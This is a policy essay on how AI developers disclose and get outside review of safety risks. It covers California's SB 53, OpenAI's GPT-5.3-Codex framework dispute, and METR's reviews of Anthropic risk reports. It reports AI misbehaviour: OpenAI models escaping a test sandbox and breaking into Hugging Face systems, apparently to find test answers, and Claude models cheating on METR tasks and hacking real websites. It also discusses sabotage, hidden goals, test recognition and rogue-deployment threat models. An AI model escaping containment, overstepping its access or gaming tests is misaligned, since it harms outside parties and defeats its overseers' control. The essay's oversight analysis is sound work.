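Greenblatt also thinks most of the risk from AI probably comes from models that companies use internally. A company may use a model for some time before releasing it, and may keep a more capable one to itself. If reports appear only at launch, people may come to think the danger begins then. Greenblatt would prefer companies to report every three months, or within a set period after release, such as a month. They would also have to report on an unreleased model if it was much more capable than their public ones and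 they had used it for long enough.

The drawback is that a company might start using a dangerous model before its next report is due. Greenblatt accepts this as long as progress is fairly slow and companies prepare safeguards for models somewhat more capable than their current ones. If progress became much faster, companies would have to report more often. Requiring a report before internal use would avoid the delay but make the rush worse, and companies would resist revealing unannounced models.

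Greenblatt concedes that adding requirements to the existing release process may be the only practical option. Tying documentation to releases gives outsiders a clear moment to complain, as they did when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card. But Google's excuse that the release was only "experimental" would not work if documentation were due on a fixed date.

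## GPT-5.3-Codex: a system card read against California's law

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety report with each new frontier model. OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February. Within days, a watchdog group compared the system card with OpenAI's safety framework and accused the company of breaking the law. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was ambiguous.

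### What SB 53 requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually known by its bill number, SB 53. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Many developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve. SB 53 made publication mandatory and required the companies to follow their frameworks.

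AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Its main duties fall on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must:

- publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards and manages the risks of using its models internally, and comply with it;
- publish a report by the time it releases a new model, summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk, the role of outside testers and the other steps it took to follow the framework (a system card can serve as this report);
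- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith;
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each violation can cost a company up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. They also took assessments of internal use out of public view; companies send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

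The law doesn't specify how strict a framework must be. Each company chooses its thresholds and safeguards, so a dispute about compliance will often depend on how the company worded its framework.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on officials. A developer that signs the code gives its fuller report on each model to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary. CIO Dive says the code also requires technical documentation for EU officials to review. Officials can examine evidence that outsiders never see, which leaves outsiders with less text to compare with what the company does. In an earlier letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to treat companies that had signed the code as compliant with state requirements, but SB 53 does not include such a provision.

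### The complaint

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its framework. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no "definitive evidence" the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. The model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

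OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires, among other things, "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of models rated High in cybersecurity. These safeguards are meant to contain a model that acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by sabotaging research, while the company's own staff are using it. The framework lists no such requirement for models rated High in biology or AI research.

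The watchdog group, the Midas Project, put the two documents together. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported its argument, which runs as follows:

1. SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow its published framework.
2. OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the framework requires misalignment safeguards at that level.
3. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before it deployed the model.
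4. OpenAI could not excuse itself by saying that the model lacked autonomy. It had no definitive proof of this, and an earlier, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.
5. If the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI had addressed the second step in a note in the system card. "We recently realized that the existing wording in our Preparedness Framework is ambiguous," it wrote. Readers might think that any High rating for cybersecurity triggered the safeguards, but OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when this capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

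The phrase does appear in the same table of the framework, but in the column that describes the risks of a High rating. One risk listed there is that a model with High cyber capability, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", could escape OpenAI's controls. The next column lists the required safeguards and has no such condition.

### Which reading fits the text

OpenAI's reading makes some sense, since a safeguard should match a risk and this risk depends on autonomy. A second table supports it weakly. Its entry for long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is rated High in any category, which could mean that the report is required only when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High rating.

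An appendix to the framework supports the critics. It lists claims that OpenAI could use to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough, and the first is that the model cannot act autonomously. Under the appendix, OpenAI would satisfy the requirement by using tests as evidence that the model lacks autonomy. The system card instead treats the lack of autonomy as a reason the requirement doesn't apply, so OpenAI avoids having to prove it to the same standard.

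| Question | Framework, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When does OpenAI need misalignment safeguards? | At High cyber capability, "for large-scale internal deployment" | When High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| How can it show that a model lacks autonomy? | With tests that "show the model cannot act autonomously" | It lacks "robust evaluations" and relies on substitutes |
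| What must monitoring do, if OpenAI relies on it? | Detect and prevent harm | Existing monitoring reviews actions afterwards and would not be adequate for a safeguards report |

The card also contains evidence on both sides of the autonomy question. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in another test of planning and carrying out multi-stage operations. When it stopped early in tests by the security company Irregular, it had often given up or asked for hints despite instructions not to.

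OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Based on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, it said the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored the bill, replied that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company may adopt any safety plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

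In court, the ambiguity might help OpenAI against a charge of making misleading statements, because SB 53 has a good-faith exemption for those. The law has no equivalent exemption for failing to comply with a framework, so on that charge a judge would probably have to decide what OpenAI's framework required.

### After the complaint

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action over the complaint is known as of early December 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone acted on it. Officials in New York City could say that they had received few complaints about hiring software, but California had a detailed complaint within weeks of its law taking effect.

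OpenAI had promised to make its meaning "more explicit in future versions" of the framework. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company said it was rewriting the document. By September, it had still not updated the April 2025 text, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the company's restructuring. Anyone who read only the framework would still have found the wording that OpenAI called ambiguous. On 18 November, OpenAI described its current safeguards on a separate page, *Managing frontier AI risk*. It is unclear whether it has published a new version of the framework.

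Meanwhile, OpenAI had changed which document the law applies to. In May it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and named that as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The new document leaves out the disputed requirement. It commits OpenAI to use "appropriate safety mitigations" and not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. It also omits the older framework's promise to stop development at the highest danger level. Not For Private Gain called the new document "watered-down" and objected that OpenAI now says only that it "may solicit" input from outside experts. The older commitment to outside testing was also conditional, applying only if OpenAI decided that a model warranted deeper testing.

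A complaint like the Midas Project's would now be harder to bring. OpenAI could break a promise in the Preparedness Framework without necessarily violating the separate framework it has named under SB 53, although a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk could still be illegal. OpenAI may not have written the new document in response to the complaint, since it also needed a public summary for the EU code. But SB 53 gives every company a reason to promise less in the document the state can enforce.

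### Had OpenAI's models reached "Critical"?

The argument about autonomy returned in July, when OpenAI admitted that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a stronger model that it had not released. Hugging Face had already reported the attack publicly.

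Critics asked whether these models had reached "Critical", the level above High. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. The framework then requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

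Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, put the question to several people. Calvin thought the internal model appeared to meet the definition. Johnston agreed on "a plain reading", but said OpenAI could argue that the flaws involved did not cover "all severity levels". That argument would not be enough, because the second condition doesn't mention severity, though OpenAI could still dispute whether the attack was novel or the goal broad enough. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the level, but promised a technical report.

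Johnston also used OpenAI's February defence against the company. OpenAI had said misalignment safeguards became necessary when a model had long-range autonomy, and these models had reportedly operated on their own for days. "So where are the safeguards now," he asked. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's later acknowledgement that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI could reply that the requirement covers large-scale internal deployment, and that it was still testing these models. If that is right, following the framework as the Midas Project read it might not have prevented the intrusion.

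On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. In February, it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on the basis of similar uncertainty. It imposed its strictest security controls on work with Astra but did not yet rate the model Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face incident and a longer hold on the largest planned run. The company estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

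OpenAI decided it was safe to resume the largest run and restarted it on 28 August, four days before *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI had also not updated its framework, which said the company expected to do so before any model reached Critical. Not For Private Gain argued that the company was improvising safeguards it should have specified in advance. However, the slowdown was costly, and it shows that a rating can affect development even when a company rates its own model.

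OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical and said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. This implies that OpenAI did not consider the July models Critical, but it did not explain why in that announcement.

State officials outside California also questioned OpenAI. In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. The letter was part of a 15-state effort to make the company disclose more about the incident, which the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office describes in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

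### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the July incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites reporting by Politico. The law's definitions help explain why. For example, losing control of a model is reportable only if someone dies or is injured. During drafting, lawmakers had narrowed some categories to incidents that caused actual harm.

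On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another organisation's security and compromising its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The company had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary.

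California's legislative session was almost over, and The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. The changes would address the gap that the July incident revealed but, as reported, not the gap behind the February complaint, which is that a company can decide for itself what its framework means.

### Who interprets the framework

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and decides whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model when that is unclear. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decisions and can act without the group. A board committee can overrule the leadership. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested delays to models. The committee is a real check, but outsiders do not know which models it delayed or why.

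Publication helped the critics. Without the framework and the system card, the Midas Project would have had no requirement to cite and no rating to apply it to. OpenAI's explanation in February also gave critics a condition they could test in July. Within a few days, an outside group found what looked like a violation, which is faster than most scrutiny of voluntary safety documents.

OpenAI gave the critics an explanation and promised to reword the framework. It made its larger changes, including the pause in training and the wider monitoring, only after its models had broken into another company's systems. In its February card, OpenAI had already admitted that it lacked good tests of autonomy and that its monitoring could not prevent harm. Those admissions were public, but nobody outside the company is known to have made it fix the problems before July.

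By calling the wording ambiguous, OpenAI may also have avoided SB 53's requirement to publish and justify a material change to its framework. It said it was explaining what it had always meant, and it put the explanation in the system card for one model. To close this gap, California could require a company to publish any interpretation that narrows a safeguard, with reasons, in the framework itself before relying on it. The Attorney General could also publish a decision on complaints like this one, so that other companies would know whether a similar defence would work.

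Outside experts could help with the factual questions in these disputes, such as whether a model can work autonomously. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would begin evaluating its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

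## Anthropic's risk reports: publication with an outside reviewer

By November 2026, when OpenAI invited METR and three other organisations inside, METR had been reviewing Anthropic's safety arguments for more than a year. Anthropic writes a risk report and gives METR the full text, including passages it will redact from the public version. METR asks questions, gets some answers that Anthropic won't publish, and then publishes its own assessment of the argument. METR can therefore see some of what Anthropic withholds and say whether it matters, whereas readers of the Claude Opus 4 system card could only guess at what had been left out.

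### When Anthropic needs a reviewer

The first report, in 2025, was a trial run. Anthropic published the first regular one in February 2026, after rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy to require a report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risks are acceptable, so an outside reviewer can criticise the decision but not block it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires outside review only when a model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusion. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, which it revised in April and again in July 2026. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has also been able to request a review. Anthropic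 did not think any model in the first two reports had crossed the threshold, so it sought METR's reviews of those reports voluntarily.

### October 2025: a question that exposed an error

Anthropic's 2025 report covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

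Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what else METR received, including a draft of an internal critique, sample data from the tests behind the Claude 4 system card, and permission to ask Apollo Research about the early version of Opus 4 that Apollo had tested.

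METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its judgement would depend on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for mentioning misbehaviour in its written reasoning. Google later made the mistake of doing so in a training run. METR published the checklist but not Anthropic's answers. It wanted to test the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had completed only one interview by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

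Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. No reader of the public text could have discovered the error, because Anthropic itself had been mistaken about its training. The exchange is good evidence that a reviewer with access can prompt an inquiry that publication alone would not.

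METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic was too confident in its tests. Anthropic's claim about hidden reasoning covered only complex tasks, and METR thought recognising a test might be simple enough for a model to do without writing anything down. Good behaviour during tests would then be weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. METR also wanted Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what result would have changed the conclusion. Stein-Perlman had made a similar complaint about system cards.

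An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. The totals fell because Anthropic had revised its report or answered METR's questions in the meantime.

### Four tests for redactions

METR judges Anthropic's redactions by four tests, which are now part of Anthropic's policy. It applied them to the 2025 report and to the next one, on Claude Opus 4.6.

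| Test | 2025 report | Opus 4.6 report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: what kind of material is missing, and how much? | Small passages on training methods, differences between models and internal research | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| Justification: are the stated reasons right? | Yes | Mostly; METR would have worded one of them differently |
| Balance: does the company's interest in secrecy outweigh the public's interest in knowing? | Yes, on balance | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
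| Materiality: do the missing passages affect METR's disagreements or conclusions? | Only some details about how the models differed | Not much |

In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. In response, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power behind Opus 4, but it did not publish the figure.

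The tests apply only to passages that Anthropic wrote into a report and then removed. In 2026, METR also saw private evidence that had never been in the reports, but it did not assess whether Anthropic should have published that evidence. A company could therefore pass all four tests by keeping an awkward fact out of the first draft, unless the reviewer asked about it.

### March 2026: agreement with more doubts

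In February 2026, Anthropic made a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6. METR received the unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though this time it was "uncertain" about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives two main reasons. Anthropic had not studied in depth whether the model recognised its tests as artificial. Anthropic's assessment had also missed some less serious kinds of misbehaviour, so it might have missed others. For example, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

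METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This track record is reasonable evidence about the model, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release Opus 4.6.

Anthropic resolved some of METR's doubts in private. METR had questioned why Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research, and dropped the point after Anthropic explained the cause. Readers aren't told what the cause was. Anthropic also told METR privately that one set of experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated a worrying ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

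METR published two versions of this review. The first assesses the report as METR received it on 11 February, and the second assesses a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March, after seeing METR's criticisms. The second version lists two fewer significant issues and six fewer minor ones. One of the objections METR dropped was that Anthropic had considered only one stage of training as a likely source of dangerous goals, when others could produce them too.

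METR (2026) recommends the first version to readers, which is sensible because that version shows how good the argument was before an outsider helped improve it. If METR had published only the second, readers might have thought that Anthropic had found and fixed the argument's weaknesses by itself.

### May 2026: the right conclusion on inadequate evidence

METR next reviewed one section of the February risk report, on whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even the company's entry-level researchers. The model did too well on most of the relevant tests for them to rule out that it could, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

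For this review, METR saw the survey questions, a summary of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers, and some results from internal monitoring of the pace of research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey:

- The most reassuring answer available was that the model had a less than 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have given the same answer.
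- Anthropic told employees that the survey was a main input to deciding whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. One heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Five employees gave more worrying answers, and Anthropic followed up with only those five. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but some people might find it difficult to repeat a worrying answer in a direct conversation.

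Anthropic had reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR's March review repeated Anthropic's claim that all five employees had changed their answers after the follow-up. While preparing the May review, METR learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question. Readers had more reason to believe Anthropic's error because an outside organisation had repeated it.

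METR also objected to the argument itself. AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example if models ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR also said Anthropic had used AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development, without showing that AI would automate AI research before those other fields.

METR found the evidence "inadequate" to support the conclusion but still agreed with it. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field. METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

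METR again published two versions and recommended the original. The updated one leaves out the complaint about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

### What a favourable review can miss

In all three reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's argument instead of building its own. This makes good use of a reviewer's time, but the reviewer may miss the same dangers that the developer overlooked. For this reason, the researchers who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case without inside access made their own list of dangers.

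Anthropic later disclosed an oversight of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that filters meant to block help with bioweapons had not run on conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic searched those conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. But its February report had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, and the company now rates the risk at that time as low instead of very low. METR had reviewed only the section on automated research, and even a reviewer of the weapons sections would have had to ask about a system Anthropic had not mentioned to find the oversight.

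METR also had to take some of Anthropic's information on trust, such as the 2025 estimates of computing power, which it could not directly verify. It recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents, since reporting none means little if the company has not looked hard for them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, made a similar point about the August 2026 report. Anthropic argued that its monitoring would catch seriously misbehaving models, but it had missed three incidents in which its models hacked real websites during tests, and found them only in a later review prompted by the events at OpenAI. In a follow-up letter, a US congressman's office asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no others (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

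Anthropic chooses its reviewers, which gives them a reason to avoid offending it. Under a policy meant to limit this, reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and their income should not depend entirely on companies like Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve the choice.

The policy also promises that reviewers can publish anything that isn't confidential. But Anthropic could veto METR's March and May reviews, because the two organisations were still trying out the process. It did not use the veto, and its only redaction was to make METR describe one minor issue more vaguely. METR could also tell people that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details.

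### How others summarised the reviews

A verdict like METR's in May is easy to misreport because METR both agreed with Anthropic and found the evidence inadequate. Two small websites gave very different accounts of the March review. PulseAugur (2026), which publishes AI-written summaries, fairly reported that METR had found the risk low but urged deeper analysis, and also mentioned METR's doubts about the tests.

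The other headline was Foxxelabs' *Major Safety Issues Found in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 Following Independent Review* (2026). The article credited METR with finding that the model had knowingly supported work on chemical weapons during testing. That finding is not in METR's 3 March version or in its list of issues removed since February. Foxxelabs may have confused METR's findings with Anthropic's own.

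Neither site is prominent enough to show what most people took from the review. It is also unclear whether a favourable verdict from METR makes readers less likely to question Anthropic. The worry is reasonable because METR marked "agree" or "mostly agree" beside every claim it assessed in 2025, including those whose reasoning it criticised. A hurried official could copy those words into a briefing and leave out the criticism.

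### METR's report on four companies

METR also published its own assessment in May 2026, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. The report covers a period of time rather than a particular release, much as Greenblatt recommended for companies' own reports.

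METR asked whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It examined whether the agents were able to do this, might try, and could succeed despite the safeguards. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to prevent within months.

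The companies had no right to approve the report, which is an improvement on Anthropic's veto. But each could remove or anonymise its own private information, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the omission was highly relevant to its conclusions. Each could also leave without the public being told, at any point before approving the use of that information. New York employers who paid for a hiring audit and then kept it private were in a similar position.

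METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its report. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Those decisions are defensible in a pilot that any company could abandon, but readers can't learn from this report which company has the weakest safeguards. The reviews of Anthropic's reports at least attach each criticism to a named company.

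### Who reviewed the August 2026 report?

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with an unreleased model and the company's higher estimate of misalignment risk, which went from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's coverage treated the problem with the contractors' filters as more serious.

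Anthropic's policy lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review but does not require it to. Mowshowitz and The Next Web both reported that the Trust had not requested one for this report, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so next time.

But METR later published two outside reviews of the report, according to its *Updates*. The first, on 20 October, covered the section on misalignment, and the second, on 5 November, covered the section on automated research. The Trust may have requested them later, or Anthropic may have arranged them itself, as it had before. Someone who read only the August coverage could easily believe that nobody outside the company ever reviewed the report. The delay made the reviews less useful, since METR had already evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, by 22 September. METR lists no review of the section on biological and chemical weapons,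 where Anthropic disclosed the filter problem.

Anthropic had also asked one of its own models, Mythos 5, to review a draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The 24-minute review criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an incident especially informative about its models' alignment when it could have published a summary. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair and published them with the report. A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, but the criticism gave outsiders a specific redaction to ask about.

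### Auditors for six companies

Reuters reported on 3 December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The companies also agreed to form internal safety teams.

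Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know the standards. It is unclear whether the auditors will publish their findings, as METR does, or give them only to the companies and the government. If the findings stay private, the public may learn only that each company has an auditor, and outsiders will be unable to spot an error like the one in Anthropic's survey.
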